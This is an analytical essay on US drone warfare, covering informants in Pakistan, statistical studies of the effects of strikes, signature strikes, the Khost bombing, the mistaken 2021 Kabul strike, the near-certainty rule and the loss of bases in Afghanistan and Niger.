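Pakistan's help was biased toward targeting its own enemies. Saeed and Spagat write that Pakistani agencies offered the CIA militants who had carried out attacks inside Pakistan. Mir also describes extensive covert help against al-Qaeda and the Pakistani Taliban, despite deep disagreements between the two governments over Afghanistan. A partner that supplies names has a large say in who is killed and little reason to name its own allies.

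Mir considered conditions for a drone campaign much less favorable in Yemen. The leaked 2013 Pentagon study had found gaps in surveillance and few leads there, and the state could offer little support.

The theory has more trouble explaining the Afghan Taliban. American forces used similar methods against them on a large scale, especially from 2010 to 2013 and again from 2017, but Mir saw no comparable damage. He told the Irregular Warfare Podcast that he still had no good explanation, but suggested that local support and a more bureaucratic organisation may have protected them. According to Mir's *Explaining Effectiveness in Modern Counterinsurgency* (2018), the theory did fit several older campaigns, including India's in Punjab and Britain's in Malaya. But those governments had soldiers and police among the population, which makes legibility much easier to achieve.

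### Measuring the effect on violence

Mir and Moore (2019), in *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, tried to measure what the campaign did to insurgent violence. Officials had told them that Musharraf offered the CIA a "flight box" over North Waziristan, where its drones could operate. Because Pakistan let the drones fly over some of its tribal areas and not others, the researchers could compare the two. They took the change in violence where drones flew and subtracted the change where they didn't:

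$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{drones}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{no drones}}$$

The subtraction removes anything that affected both areas equally, such as a hard winter or a change of government.

By this measure, the programme reduced attacks by about 9 to 13 a month and casualties by about 51 to 86 a month. In the year before it began, the area had about 21 attacks and 100 casualties a month, so attacks fell by 43% to 62% and casualties by 51% to 86%.

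The direct damage from the strikes was too small to explain all of this. According to Saeed and Spagat's summary, Mir and Moore attribute about 75% of the effect to anticipation of further strikes. Militants used their phones less, travelled less and began to suspect one another of spying. Even when recruits were available, commanders worried that they might be spies. In an account carried by KENW (2012), two Taliban fighters told a journalist in Peshawar that the drones had changed everything for al-Qaeda and its local allies. Informants probably contributed to this fear as much as the aircraft did, since militants had less to fear from a drone's camera if they were sure nobody could identify them.

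### Doubts about the estimates

Mir and Moore's method works only if violence in the two areas would have changed in parallel without the drone programme. The flight area was not chosen at random, and Pakistani army operations may have affected one area more than the other. If militants fled the drones and attacked people in neighbouring districts instead, violence would have risen in the comparison area and made the programme look more effective than it was.

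Rigterink (2020), in *The Wane of Command*, notes that a comparison within the tribal areas also leaves out attacks in the rest of Pakistan and abroad, which arguably matter more in a campaign against international terrorists. Rigterink instead compared strikes that killed a militant leader with strikes that missed, reasoning that the difference is largely luck. In three of the six months after a hit, the leader's group carried out 48% to 70% more attacks worldwide than after a miss. Rigterink thinks the most likely explanation is that new leaders struggled to control their men.

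Mahmood and Jetter (2019), in *Military Intervention via Drone Strikes*, used wind to estimate how drone strikes affect terrorism. They found fewer strikes on days with strong gusts. Wind has no other obvious effect on terrorism, so if fewer attacks follow windy days, the drop in strikes is probably the cause. On this basis, they attributed 16% of terrorist attacks in Pakistan from 2006 to 2016, and 2,964 deaths, to drone strikes.

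Saeed and Spagat took a similar approach, using cloud, rain and the closure of a drone base, presumably Shamsi. They concluded that each strike caused at least one suicide bombing within a month, usually less than 400 km away, and that strikes accounted for 27% to 33% of all suicide bombings in Pakistan from July 2008 to 2016. The base closure looks like the weakest part of this design, because the crisis that led Pakistan to evict the Americans from Shamsi could itself have affected militant violence.

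These results conflict less than they seem to. Mir and Moore estimate the effect on a district of having drones overhead for years, including on days without strikes. The weather studies estimate the effect of one more strike, anywhere in Pakistan, once the campaign is under way. Drones could have weakened the militants in Waziristan while also provoking bombings elsewhere in the country.

Page and Williams (2021), in *Drones, Afghanistan, and beyond*, criticise such studies more broadly for counting attacks while paying little attention to local society. Some even treat the Afghan and Pakistani Taliban as one organisation. Page and Williams did fieldwork in Nangarhar, in eastern Afghanistan, and found that drone use had seriously undermined the local institutions that helped communities resist insurgents. Those communities might otherwise have been useful partners.

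The evidence that the campaign hurt al-Qaeda and the Pakistani Taliban in Waziristan is fairly strong, because the interviews and the violence data agree. It's much less clear that Pakistan as a whole became safer. Drones, interception and Pakistani help all increased during the same few years, so nobody can say how well the campaign would have gone without that help.

### Signature strikes

The CIA's drone strikes in Pakistan at first targeted known individuals, and were called "personality strikes". In 2008 the agency added signature strikes, which target people for their behaviour without knowing their identity. A Bush administration official called the new threshold "a sort of 'reasonable man' standard", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes*. Officials gave journalists examples of targets, such as training camps and fighters who might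 cross into Afghanistan, but how much evidence a strike required remained unclear, according to ProPublica's *Drone War Doctrine We Know Nothing About*. Within a few years, most strikes in Pakistan were reportedly signature strikes.

Reuters calculated from American government data that since the summer of 2008 the CIA had killed about 12 times as many low-level fighters as mid- to high-level leaders. According to Reason's *Reports*, NBC News reviewed classified reports covering 14 months in 2010 and 2011 and found that they listed about one in four of the dead as "other militants", the label for people whose affiliation the agency didn't know.

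Behaviour is a poor substitute for a name because most men in any district aren't militants. In an invented example, one man in 50 is a militant, and a pattern of behaviour seen on video fits 90% of militants and 5% of other men. Among 1,000 men, the pattern fits 18 of the 20 militants and 49 of the 980 others, so about 73% of the men it fits are not militants. If an informant first points to a group of men, half of whom are militants, then about 95% of the men in that group who fit the pattern are militants. An informant can therefore make the same video much more reliable for identifying militants.

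Published casualty counts seem more favourable. The think tank New America recorded at least 2.4 civilian deaths per strike under President Bush and 0.4 under President Obama, when signature strikes were common. Saeed and Spagat cite Hugh Gusterson, who studies drone warfare, as suggesting that crews spared civilians by watching people for longer before firing. This may partly explain the difference, along with better drones and tighter rules.

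But the counts depend on knowing who the dead were, and a signature strike leaves that uncertain. The government could count any military-age male in a strike zone as a combatant, according to HuffPost's *CIA Hostage-Killing Strike Underscores 'Close Enough' Nature Of Drone Targeting*. Munter, the former ambassador to Pakistan, objected that one man's combatant was another man's "chump who went to a meeting". Militants often sealed off the site of a strike, so outsiders had trouble checking either account of who had died.

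### The bombing at Khost

The CIA's eagerness for a source close to al-Qaeda's leaders led to its deadliest loss in 25 years, as Garber recounts in a review of Joby Warrick's book *The Triple Agent*. In January 2009 Ali bin Zeid, a Jordanian intelligence officer, brought in Humam al-Balawi, a doctor who wrote violently anti-Western blogs. After three days of questioning, Balawi seemed to give in, and he later offered to go to Pakistan's tribal areas to spy.

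By that autumn he had sent back a video of himself with Atiyah Abd al-Rahman, a close aide to bin Laden. In November he reported that he was treating Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's second in command, whom no Westerner had seen since 2002. His medical description of Zawahiri matched what the CIA knew, and the agency's director, Leon Panetta, briefed President Obama.

CIA officers arranged to meet Balawi on 30 December at their base near Khost, in eastern Afghanistan. Guards let him through the first security checks because they had orders to treat him as a welcome guest. He then detonated an explosive vest, killing seven CIA employees and contractors and two other people, including bin Zeid.

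Balawi had been working for al-Qaeda. Panetta told CIA staff in a message printed in Washingtonian's *CIA Releases Report on Deadly Afghanistan Bombing* (2010) that the agency had independently verified some of Balawi's earlier information. But accurate reports didn't prove that he was loyal, because al-Qaeda could give him true information to pass on. Darren LaBonte, the CIA officer who worked with bin Zeid in Jordan, had thought Balawi "too good to be true" and worried that the case was moving too fast, that too many people were involved and that Balawi was dictating the terms.

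Nobody formally vetted Balawi. Warrick says this was because the CIA was busy with two wars, an allied service had recruited him, and senior officials were eager for a major success. CBS News reported that Jordanian warnings about him didn't reach everyone who needed them. The Los Angeles Times article *CIA inquiry finds 'systemic breakdowns' in Afghan bombing that killed agents* reports that colleagues missed key information because some of the team used email and instant messages instead of official cables. Panetta disciplined no one but set up a unit to vet the riskiest sources.

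Jordan gave the CIA access to Balawi, whom it would have struggled to recruit itself, but the CIA also had to rely on Jordan's judgement of him. Meeting him in person was a sensible way to test that judgement. It required a base close enough for him to reach, which also exposed the officers to an attack by him.

### Killing informants and hiding from drones

Informants in Waziristan faced similar danger with far less protection. A militant squad called the Khorasan Mujahideen hunted suspected spies there, filmed their confessions, killed them and dumped the bodies as a warning. In a 2009 video, 19-year-old Habibur Rehman said he had taken money to drop tracking chips at houses used by al-Qaeda and the Taliban. His captors shot him. A captive's confession is weak evidence, and the militants probably killed many people who had nothing to do with the CIA.

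These reprisals must have made new informants harder to find, though nobody can count the people who decided to keep quiet. The economists Coyne and Hall quote David Rohde, an American journalist and former Taliban captive, as writing that civilians in the tribal areas "inhabit a hell on earth" and that both sides abused them.

Drawing on Mir's research, Rigterink notes that militant leaders also gave up phones and stopped attending meetings, and that some were out of contact with their men for months. This made the leaders harder to find, but it also made it difficult for their men to follow orders.

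American commandos found letters on the subject in bin Laden's house in 2011. In one from October 2010, he told Atiyah, the aide in Balawi's video, that he was inclined to move most of the men out of Waziristan. He warned that the Americans had photographed the area for so many years that they could pick out houses with more male visitors than usual, and he advised travelling only under heavy cloud. He also recommended the Afghan province of Kunar because its mountains and trees would hide his men from aircraft, but he added that they would not protect them from traitors.

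If militants followed the advice about clouds, cloud would have affected their movements as well as the drones, which complicates Saeed and Spagat's use of the weather. The resulting error probably makes their estimate of the harm too low, since cloudy spells would have brought fewer strikes but easier travel for bombers.

Bin Laden had no phone or internet connection at the house and sent his messages by courier. The CIA found him by tracking one of the couriers.

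## Mistaken strikes and the limits of watching from the air

On 29 August 2021, a day before the last American troops left Afghanistan, a Reaper fired a Hellfire missile into a courtyard in Kabul and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. American drones had followed the target, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, for eight hours, and the people watching had misread much of what he did.

### Eight hours in Kabul

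Three days earlier, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Islamic State's Afghan branch, had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans at the Kabul airport. In the 36 hours before the drone strike, American commanders received more than 60 reports of further threats, some of which conflicted with the drone footage. Many of the reports mentioned a white Toyota Corolla, which narrowed the search very little because the Corolla is the most common car in Afghanistan.

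General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded American forces in the region, described the day's events in a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021). As many as six Reapers were watching a compound that intelligence had linked to ISIS-K planners when a white Corolla drove up.

| Local time | What the drones filmed |
|---|---|
| 8:52 | The Corolla arrives at the compound, and a man there hands over a bag |
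| 9:05 | The car picks up another man, who is also carrying a bag |
| 9:35 | Three men enter a building that includes the office of Ahmadi's employer, Nutrition and Education International |
| 11:19 | The men unload bags and jugs from the car |
| 12:11 | The car stops at another office building, where it stays until 1:27 |
| 2:00 | The car returns to the aid group's office, where men load the trunk |
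| 3:47 | The car leaves with four men and drops off the passengers on the way |
| 4:51 | The car backs into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport |
| 4:53 | The missile hits |

*Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) draws on 66 pages of the military's first investigation, which Central Command released only after a lawsuit. Analysts decided that a package in the trunk contained explosives because of its size and how carefully Ahmadi handled it. They thought his "erratic route" was meant to avoid security cameras. When a man shut the courtyard gate behind the car, an official thought he was part of the plot. In fact, Ahmadi had picked up his employer's laptop, driven colleagues to and from work, and loaded canisters of water to take home, where the supply was unreliable.

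One person interviewed by investigators said that new intelligence, received shortly before the strike, indicated that the attack on the airport would not come until the next day. The team fired anyway because it was afraid of losing the car. It believed that only two men were present and that the courtyard walls would protect people in the street. Footage from a CIA drone showed children, possibly in the car, moments before the impact. The CIA's analysts sat apart from the strike team, and their warning did not arrive in time, according to press accounts summarised in Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*.

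The missile killed Ahmadi, three of his children, his cousin Naser and five younger children. The youngest was two, according to CIVIC, a group that works to protect civilians in war.

Official accounts differ on who approved the strike. McKenzie said that the commander of the over-the-horizon strike cell, which was in Qatar, had the authority to fire. But Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* reports that General Chris Donahue, the ground commander at the Kabul airport, approved the launch. Perhaps the cell commander held the formal authority and Donahue had to agree because his troops were in danger.

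Within 20 minutes of the strike, analysts reported possible civilian deaths, and within three hours they had concluded from the video that at least three children were dead. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, still called the strike "righteous" on 1 September. The military admitted its mistake on 17 September, a week after reporters had traced Ahmadi's movements and found no evidence of a bomb. The military had cited a second explosion as proof that the car carried explosives, but the most likely cause was a propane tank behind the car.

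The warning may have been accurate. The next day someone fired rockets at the airport from a white Toyota, about 200 metres from the compound where the drones had first spotted Ahmadi. McKenzie maintained that ISIS-K used that compound, while reporters found that the building Ahmadi visited was his boss's home.

### The inspector general's findings

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led a second investigation. His team interviewed 29 people under oath, including 22 who had been directly involved in the strike. It reconstructed the day independently of the earlier reviews, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a one-page summary of a report that remains secret.

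Said concluded that the strike team had sincerely believed the car was a threat and had broken no law. He blamed errors in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes). In Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), he called the failure "an aggregate process breakdown". He did not fault the intelligence reports, but thought the team had wrongly connected them to that particular house and car. The warning was about a different Corolla, which the drones never tracked.

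The video showed a child in the compound two minutes before launch. "They 100% did not pick up on the child," Said told reporters, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*. He later said four adults and two children were visible nine seconds before launch but were easy to miss. His team had weeks to study the footage, while the strike team had only hours.

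Invented numbers help show how a long watch can make a team more confident without making it better informed. Suppose analysts begin with a 1% chance that a car belongs to a bomber, or odds of 1 to 99. They then see a bag, some jugs, a heavy box, a winding route and a closing gate, and they treat each as three times as likely if the driver is a bomber. The odds become

$$\frac{1}{99} \times 3^5 = \frac{243}{99}$$

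which is a probability of about 71%. But aid workers also carry bags and close gates. If each of these sights is just as likely with an innocent driver, the correct multiplier is 1 every time, and the probability stays at 1% however long the drones watch.

Said recommended steps to reduce confirmation bias, better information sharing during missions, and a review of how teams check for civilians. His proposals included a "red team" to argue against the prevailing interpretation.

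### Was it just a bad day?

Said presented the strike as a unique case, in which people under great pressure had little time. McKenzie was less consistent, saying that it "was not a rushed strike" but also that the team had lacked the time to study the target's pattern of life.

Critics thought the problem went well beyond one day. A former official who had watched many hours of drone footage pointed out in Just Security that after twenty years in Kabul, the military did not recognise the office of an American aid group. Lack of time is a poor excuse, because the military could have listed such places years earlier. The former official also doubted that one day's stress could explain why procedures the military had supposedly refined for two decades failed.

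Larry Lewis, a scientist who worked on every official American study of civilian harm, said in PBS's *How negligence, systemic issues lead to civilian casualties from U.S. airstrikes* that he had seen the same patterns across thousands of strikes. Human Rights Watch's *Lost Innocents* (2022) cites his conservative estimate of at least one civilian casualty incident a week for over 20 years. McKenzie and another senior commander denied that there were systemic problems.

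Lewis's estimate doesn't include the number of attacks that harmed nobody, so it isn't an error rate. But other evidence suggests that the Kabul mistake was a familiar one. According to Amnesty International USA (2021), a 2013 study by the military's Joint Staff found that misidentification was the primary cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. In The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike*, Micah Zenko, a political scientist who studies drones, said that earlier inquiries had made much the same recommendations as Said's. The critics are more convincing here, though time pressure surely made the error more likely.

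### The hostages nobody saw

In January 2015 the CIA struck an al-Qaeda compound in Pakistan, near the Afghan border, after watching it for weeks. The strike killed members of al-Qaeda, but it also killed two aid workers the group was holding hostage: Warren Weinstein, a 73-year-old American, and Giovanni Lo Porto, a 37-year-old Italian.

In *Remarks on the Deaths of Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto*, Obama (2015) said that the intelligence for the strike included hundreds of hours of surveillance and that officials had believed no civilians were present. Analysts were certain that the compound had exactly four occupants. After the strike, they watched people remove bodies from the rubble until "boom, two more come out", an official said in a report carried by the Press Herald.

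CorpWatch notes that the CIA had also used the drone's heat sensors to search for hidden people. But an infrared camera detects heat from the surfaces in its view, so a person under a thick roof or below ground may not appear. Analysts presumably counted the occupants largely by watching who went in and out, which would miss a prisoner who never left.

Al-Qaeda may have kept the two men underground. An Italian autopsy found no blast wounds on Lo Porto's body and suggested that he had suffocated, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Sorry for killing your son, CIA tells drone strike victim's family* (2016). His family's lawyer doubted that the hostages had stayed underground for an entire month. An American official admitted that the surveillance had been "near-persistent" but not constant, so the drones could have missed the men if they came outside.

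A red team had looked for flaws in the intelligence before this strike and the hostages still died, which is a reason for caution about Said's proposal. A red team might well have asked whether the jugs in Kabul held water, but it can only work with the information collected, and nothing in the 2015 intelligence pointed to hostages.

Officials told reporters that this was a signature strike. The CIA did not know that one of the al-Qaeda members inside, Ahmed Farouq, was an American citizen. It had correctly identified the compound as al-Qaeda's, but the Kabul team was tracking the wrong man from the start. More hours of video might have corrected the mistake about Ahmadi, who went to work at an aid group and came home to a house full of children. It is much less clear that more video would have revealed Weinstein and Lo Porto.

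Adam Schiff, then the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that demanding more proof than the CIA had in 2015 could end such operations.

### Did the "near certainty" rule save lives?

The 2015 strike took place under a rule President Obama had announced in May 2013 for strikes outside declared war zones. Officials had to be nearly certain that they had identified the target and that no civilians would die. The target also had to pose a continuing, imminent threat, and capture had to be not feasible. The Kabul strike was in a declared war zone and counted as self-defence, so the team needed only "reasonable certainty".

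Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021), in *Double Standards*, tested whether the stricter rule had reduced civilian deaths in Pakistan. They used casualty figures compiled by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, mostly from news reports and official statements, and took the midpoint of the high and low estimates for each strike. They then grouped the strikes by month and looked for a sudden drop, using the model

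$$y_m = \alpha + \beta C_m + f(m) + \varepsilon_m$$

Here $y_m$ is the number of civilian deaths in month $m$, $\alpha$ is a constant, $f(m)$ is the trend over time, and $\varepsilon_m$ is everything else that varies. $C_m$ is 0 before the rule takes effect and 1 afterwards, so $\beta$ measures the sudden change in deaths. If deaths were only continuing an existing decline, $f(m)$ would account for it and $\beta$ would be close to zero.

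The researchers dated the change to July 2011, almost two years before Obama's speech. Officials had told them the rule was already coming into use by then, and a statistical search of the data found a break at about the same time.

| | Before July 2011 | From July 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 263 | 167 |
| Civilian deaths | 607 | 90 |
| Civilian deaths per month | 11.9 | 1.7 |
| Strikes per month | 5.2 | 3.2 |
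| Average share of the dead who were not civilians | 69% | 95% |

Their main estimate was that the rule prevented about 12 civilian deaths a month, or two per strike. They also ran a simulation in which later strikes killed civilians at the earlier rate, and concluded that the rule had saved 320 lives.

Strikes clearly became less deadly for civilians. On simple averages, deaths per strike fell from 2.3 to 0.5, and the drop in the number of strikes accounts for slightly less than half of the monthly decline in deaths. The evidence that the rule caused the improvement is weaker. The researchers chose the cutoff partly by looking for a break in the casualty data, which makes the model more likely to show a drop there. Widening the comparison from 22 months on each side to 48 cut the estimate to about nine deaths a month. By the study's most cautious calculation, neither estimate was statistically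 significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers also found no sudden change when they analyzed strikes individually instead of by month.

They checked the number of strikes, the number of militants killed and the weather, and found no similar break in July 2011. These checks are useful, but the study had no comparable country without the rule, and other things were changing in Pakistan. War on the Rocks attributes the greater precision of strikes to better drones, more analysts and linguists, and improved intelligence systems, as well as to the rule. In March 2011, four months before the cutoff, a strike on a tribal council in Datta Khel killed dozens of people. One such event can greatly affect this kind of estimate, which gives most weight to the months nearest the cutoff.

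The casualty figures are also uncertain. CNA's *Drone Strikes in Pakistan* warns that civilian deaths can be hard to recognise after an air strike. This affects the government's figures more than those based on news reports, but reporters also had trouble reaching the sites.

The same researchers, Lushenko, Raman and Kreps, later argued in *How to Avoid Civilian Casualties During Drone Strikes* for extending the rule to declared war zones. They acknowledge that this could mean a difficult trade-off between protecting soldiers and protecting civilians, but say that for counterterrorism strikes "no such trade-off exists". Their data can't establish that, because they measured deaths in Pakistan but not the militant attacks that followed cancelled strikes.

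### Would people on the ground have prevented these errors?

The Kabul strike was an imperfect test of Biden's plan for over-the-horizon operations, because American troops were still at the airport, three to four kilometres from Ahmadi's house. It still seemed to show what would go wrong without observers at the scene. McKenzie said that neither American forces nor a proxy had anyone at the target, and that the troops had not really left the airport.

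The presence of those troops may have made a mistaken strike more likely. The team was trying to protect them from an attack it thought could come within minutes, and the rules for self-defence allowed it to fire with less certainty. McKenzie argued that later strikes from a distance would allow more time to watch the target and probably require a higher standard of proof. His point about time is reasonable, but the hostages died after weeks of watching under the higher standard.

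The Joint Staff's finding about misidentification also comes from a war in which the United States had troops across the country, so their presence alone was evidently not enough to prevent such mistakes. In Pakistan, civilian deaths fell sharply in the year the government was forcing the Americans out of Shamsi. Greater Pakistani cooperation is therefore unlikely to explain the drop, although the CIA may have kept its own informants.

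Still, local access helped uncover both errors. Reporters learned who Ahmadi was within two weeks by talking to his relatives and colleagues. After the 2015 strike, the CIA used informants and intercepted phone calls to work out who else had been in the compound, according to Fox News' *Should WH change drone policy after hostage deaths?*. Its sources had not told it about the hostages before the strike.

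Informants can also cause a mistaken strike. In August 2008, American special forces and Afghan commandos raided the village of Azizabad in western Afghanistan and called in aircraft. The United Nations found that about 90 civilians had died, while the American military counted 33. An Afghan court later convicted a man of giving the Americans the false information that led to the raid.

A partner government can also mislead its ally. In May 2010 an American missile strike in Yemen killed Jabir al-Shabwani, the deputy governor of Marib province, who had been trying to persuade members of al-Qaeda to surrender. Some American officials later suspected that Yemeni officials had used the United States to get rid of a political rival.

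A drone can check some of what an informant reports, such as whether a house exists or a man arrives when expected. It would have been little help in Marib if the Yemenis had given al-Shabwani's location correctly and lied about why he was there.

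## Losing bases and informants: Afghanistan and West Africa

The United States still had troops or a friendly government in the country at the time of the mistaken strikes in Kabul and Marib. It lost both in Afghanistan in August 2021, and in 2024 a military government expelled its forces from Niger, the site of its main drone base in West Africa. Comparing what American forces could do before and after each exit gives only a rough idea of how much nearby bases and informants had mattered, because governments, enemies and American priorities changed in the same years.

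### What Biden promised

In July 2021 President Biden said the United States would develop a way to "keep our eyes firmly fixed on any direct threats" in Afghanistan and to act quickly against them. After the last troops had left, he said it could "strike terrorists and targets without American boots on the ground", according to The Washington Times (2024). Senior intelligence officials had told the White House that they could maintain and even build informant networks inside Afghanistan from abroad, according to *How the CIA tracked the leader of al-Qaida*, a New York Times account carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

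The Pentagon would have preferred to keep a few special forces on the ground to guide American aircraft and advise a local army. It had fought the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria this way with 300 to 4,500 troops. But the Afghan army had collapsed, so only aircraft were left. Pettyjohn, a defence analyst, identified three places they could fly from.

Bases in Central Asia were the closest option, but Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan had charged heavily for earlier access and proved unreliable hosts. Washington even asked Russia about using its bases in the region. By April 2024, talk of a base in Uzbekistan had mostly ended. Aircraft carriers were another possibility, but the Navy would have had to assign at least three of its 11 carriers to keep one in place, and their jets would have needed tankers to reach Afghanistan and stay there. That left bases in the Persian Gulf, from which aircraft had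 to fly a long route around Iran and through Pakistani airspace.

### The killing of Ayman al-Zawahiri

At 6:18 on the morning of 31 July 2022, a drone flown by the CIA fired two Hellfire missiles at Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's successor as leader of al-Qaeda, on the balcony of a house in Kabul. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported that it was unclear where the drone had taken off.

The White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official* (2022) is the fullest official account of how the CIA found Zawahiri. The US government had known for several years of a network that it believed supported him. After the withdrawal, the CIA examined this network more closely because some officials suspected that al-Qaeda's leaders would be tempted to return to Afghanistan. In 2022 it discovered that Zawahiri's wife, his daughter and her children had moved to a house in Kabul.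 The family took precautions to avoid leading anyone to him. The house belonged to an aide to senior members of the Haqqani network, a powerful Taliban faction. Analysts eventually noticed a man there who never went out but spent long periods on an upper balcony, where he liked to read alone in the early morning.

Intelligence officials briefed the White House on 1 April. Over the next four months, a separate team of analysts tried to rule out the possibility that the man was someone other than Zawahiri. By comparison, the team that killed Zemari Ahmadi, also in Kabul, had watched him for eight hours. The CIA built a model of Zawahiri's house and studied its construction to find a way to kill him without bringing the building down on his family. It chose a type of Hellfire missile designed to kill one person. Biden authorised the strike on 25 July, and the drone killed Zawahiri on the balcony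 six days later. American officials said that nobody else died.

The official on the call would not describe the sources beyond "multiple streams of intelligence". The official said there were "zero American personnel on the ground in Kabul", which doesn't rule out Afghan agents. Seth Jones, who worked on similar operations as a civilian with American special forces, said in PRI's *US says it has killed top al-Qaeda leader* (2022) that such operations require spies on the ground as well as intercepts and imagery. The CIA probably had informants in Kabul, but nobody has confirmed this publicly.

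NPR took the strike as a sign that the United States could still monitor threats from abroad. It clearly could in this case, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The hunt started from a network that the CIA had identified while it still had bases in Afghanistan, and such knowledge goes out of date as people move, die or change sides. Zawahiri also stayed in one place, so a tip about the balcony was still useful after months of meetings.

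Nearby bases had not been enough to find Zawahiri earlier. In 2012 and 2013, when the CIA had bases just across the border in Afghanistan, its analysts were confident they knew which village in North Waziristan he was hiding in. The village had only about a dozen compounds, but they couldn't work out which was his. Mick Mulroy, a former CIA officer, suggested that the US withdrawal may have helped the CIA find him by making men like him think Afghanistan was safe.

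### One strike in five years

By April 2024, the killing of Zawahiri was still the only American strike in Afghanistan since the withdrawal. There seem to be no public reports of another by December 2026. When Air Force Times examined the policy in 2023, the armed forces, as distinct from the CIA, had carried out none. "One strike in 20 months is no one's idea of threat mitigation," Nathan Sales, the State Department's counterterrorism ambassador under President Trump, told the newspaper.

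The United States lost less of its ability to strike than the drop in strikes suggests. During the war, many air strikes protected American and Afghan soldiers in battle, and that need ended when the soldiers left or surrendered. The Biden administration had also promised to apply a stricter standard before firing. It gave counterterrorism a lower priority than competition with China, and it had other matters to settle with the Taliban. Before approving the strike on Zawahiri, Biden asked how it would affect the American hostage Mark Frerichs, the departure of Afghans who had worked with the United States, and future access to Afghan airspace.

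The Taliban also had their own reasons to fight ISIS-K. They killed at least one likely American target, the man suspected of planning the 2021 Kabul airport bombing, so the United States did not need a drone strike to kill him.

Distance still seems to have mattered. In September 2026 Pakistan said it had bombed ten sites in Afghanistan that it blamed for drone attacks a day earlier, according to Associated Press' *Pakistani airstrikes target Afghanistan after Islamabad accuses Kabul of drone attacks* (2026). Pakistan had nearby airfields and an immediate motive. It hit more sites in one round of strikes than the United States is publicly known to have hit there in five years, though this doesn't show whether Pakistan hit the right ones.

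### Was the United States "flying blind"?

Pettyjohn argued in November 2021 that, despite fewer tips and inevitable mistakes, Gulf-based drones would be good enough to disrupt plots against the United States, which was all the administration was trying to do. In Pettyjohn's view, militants who feared a drone overhead would find it harder to organise, and an occasional strike on a leader would remove skilled people.

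Sarah Kreps and Paul Lushenko, who had studied the "near certainty" rule, were much more doubtful in Brookings' *US faces immense obstacles to continued drone war in Afghanistan*. They warned that drones from Qatar would use so much fuel getting there that they might have to land somewhere closer afterwards. This objection looks weak, because a Reaper had already flown from the Gulf to eastern Afghanistan in August 2021 and carried out a strike.

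Their argument about intelligence is stronger. They expected the United States, with few human sources left, to rely more on intercepts and have less chance of catching a mistake. It had also lost information from allies. In 2017, for example, the French military helped it pursue French and Algerian fighters who had moved from Syria to join the Islamic State in Afghanistan.

Jones, by then at CSIS, told Air Force Times in 2023 that the United States was "essentially flying blind" in Afghanistan compared with the war years. Before the withdrawal, soldiers, spies and diplomats had maintained networks of Afghan and Pakistani informants. But Jones added that there had been "huge intelligence gaps" even when 100,000 American troops were in the country.

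General Kurilla, who commanded American forces in the region, told senators in March 2023 that ISIS-K could attack Western interests abroad within six months "with little to no warning". He thought the American homeland was still safe, and he called watching Afghanistan from outside "difficult but not impossible". A Pentagon spokesman was more confident and said the military could monitor the groups there and disrupt them if necessary. The options included strikes, prosecutions and freezing the groups' money.

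A year later, ISIS-K killed well over a hundred people at a concert hall near Moscow. Daniel Hoffman, a retired CIA officer, called the attack a wake-up call and told The Washington Times' podcast that the United States could no longer find and fix such people, let alone kill them. But two weeks before the attack, the American embassy in Moscow had publicly warned of attacks on concerts, so the United States knew something of the group's plans, whatever the source. Other analysts pointed out that ISIS-K was already dangerous when American troops were in Afghanistan, as the airport bombing showed.

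The evidence so far supports both Pettyjohn's claim that distant drones could reach Afghanistan and Jones's claim that they could not support a sustained campaign there. The claim that fear of drones would keep militants in check is the hardest to test. Mir and Moore found a similar effect in Waziristan, but strikes there came every few days at the campaign's peak. Afghanistan has had one strike in five years, so that fear has presumably faded.

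### Niger closes the Agadez base

The United States chose to leave Afghanistan but wanted to stay in Niger. Air Base 201, near the desert town of Agadez, opened in 2019 at a cost of more than $100 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Closes Last Drone Base in Niger*. Reapers flew from the base to track al-Qaeda and Islamic State groups across the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara.

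In July 2023 soldiers overthrew Niger's elected president. An American delegation visited the following March, but the junta's leader, General Abdourahamane Tiani, refused to meet it. On 16 March 2024, two days after the visit ended, the junta cancelled its military agreements with the United States. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Africa File Special Edition*, the junta's spokesman complained that the Americans had not shared enough of the intelligence their drones collected. Niger was supposed to gain surveillance from hosting the base, so the complaint was serious if true.

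The junta gave nearly 1,000 American personnel until 15 September to leave. They handed back their base in Niamey, the capital, on 7 July and the one at Agadez on 5 August, and finished the withdrawal on time, according to U.S. Africa Command's *U.S. Withdrawal from Niger completed* (2024). Neighbouring Chad had also ordered American forces off a base, and about 75 special forces soldiers moved from there to Europe.

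The United States had held early talks about flying drones from Benin, Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, on the coast to the south. The Institute for the Study of War mapped the area a Reaper could reach from the possible sites, using the drone's published range. The coastal bases could not cover Libya or most of Algeria, and those in Côte d'Ivoire were too far west to cover the area around Lake Chad, where the Islamic State's West African branch is strongest. An extended-range Reaper could fly somewhat farther, but it would have less time for surveillance at that distance.

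In June 2024, before the last American troops had left, a US official told Reuters that the United States' ability to monitor the threat was "degraded because of the loss of Agadez", according to The African Mirror's *With Niger exit, US intelligence dims on growing West Africa insurgencies*. Mulroy, also a former senior Pentagon official, compared the Sahel with Afghanistan and said that after leaving such places, the United States can't respond quickly to a plot and may not even hear about it.

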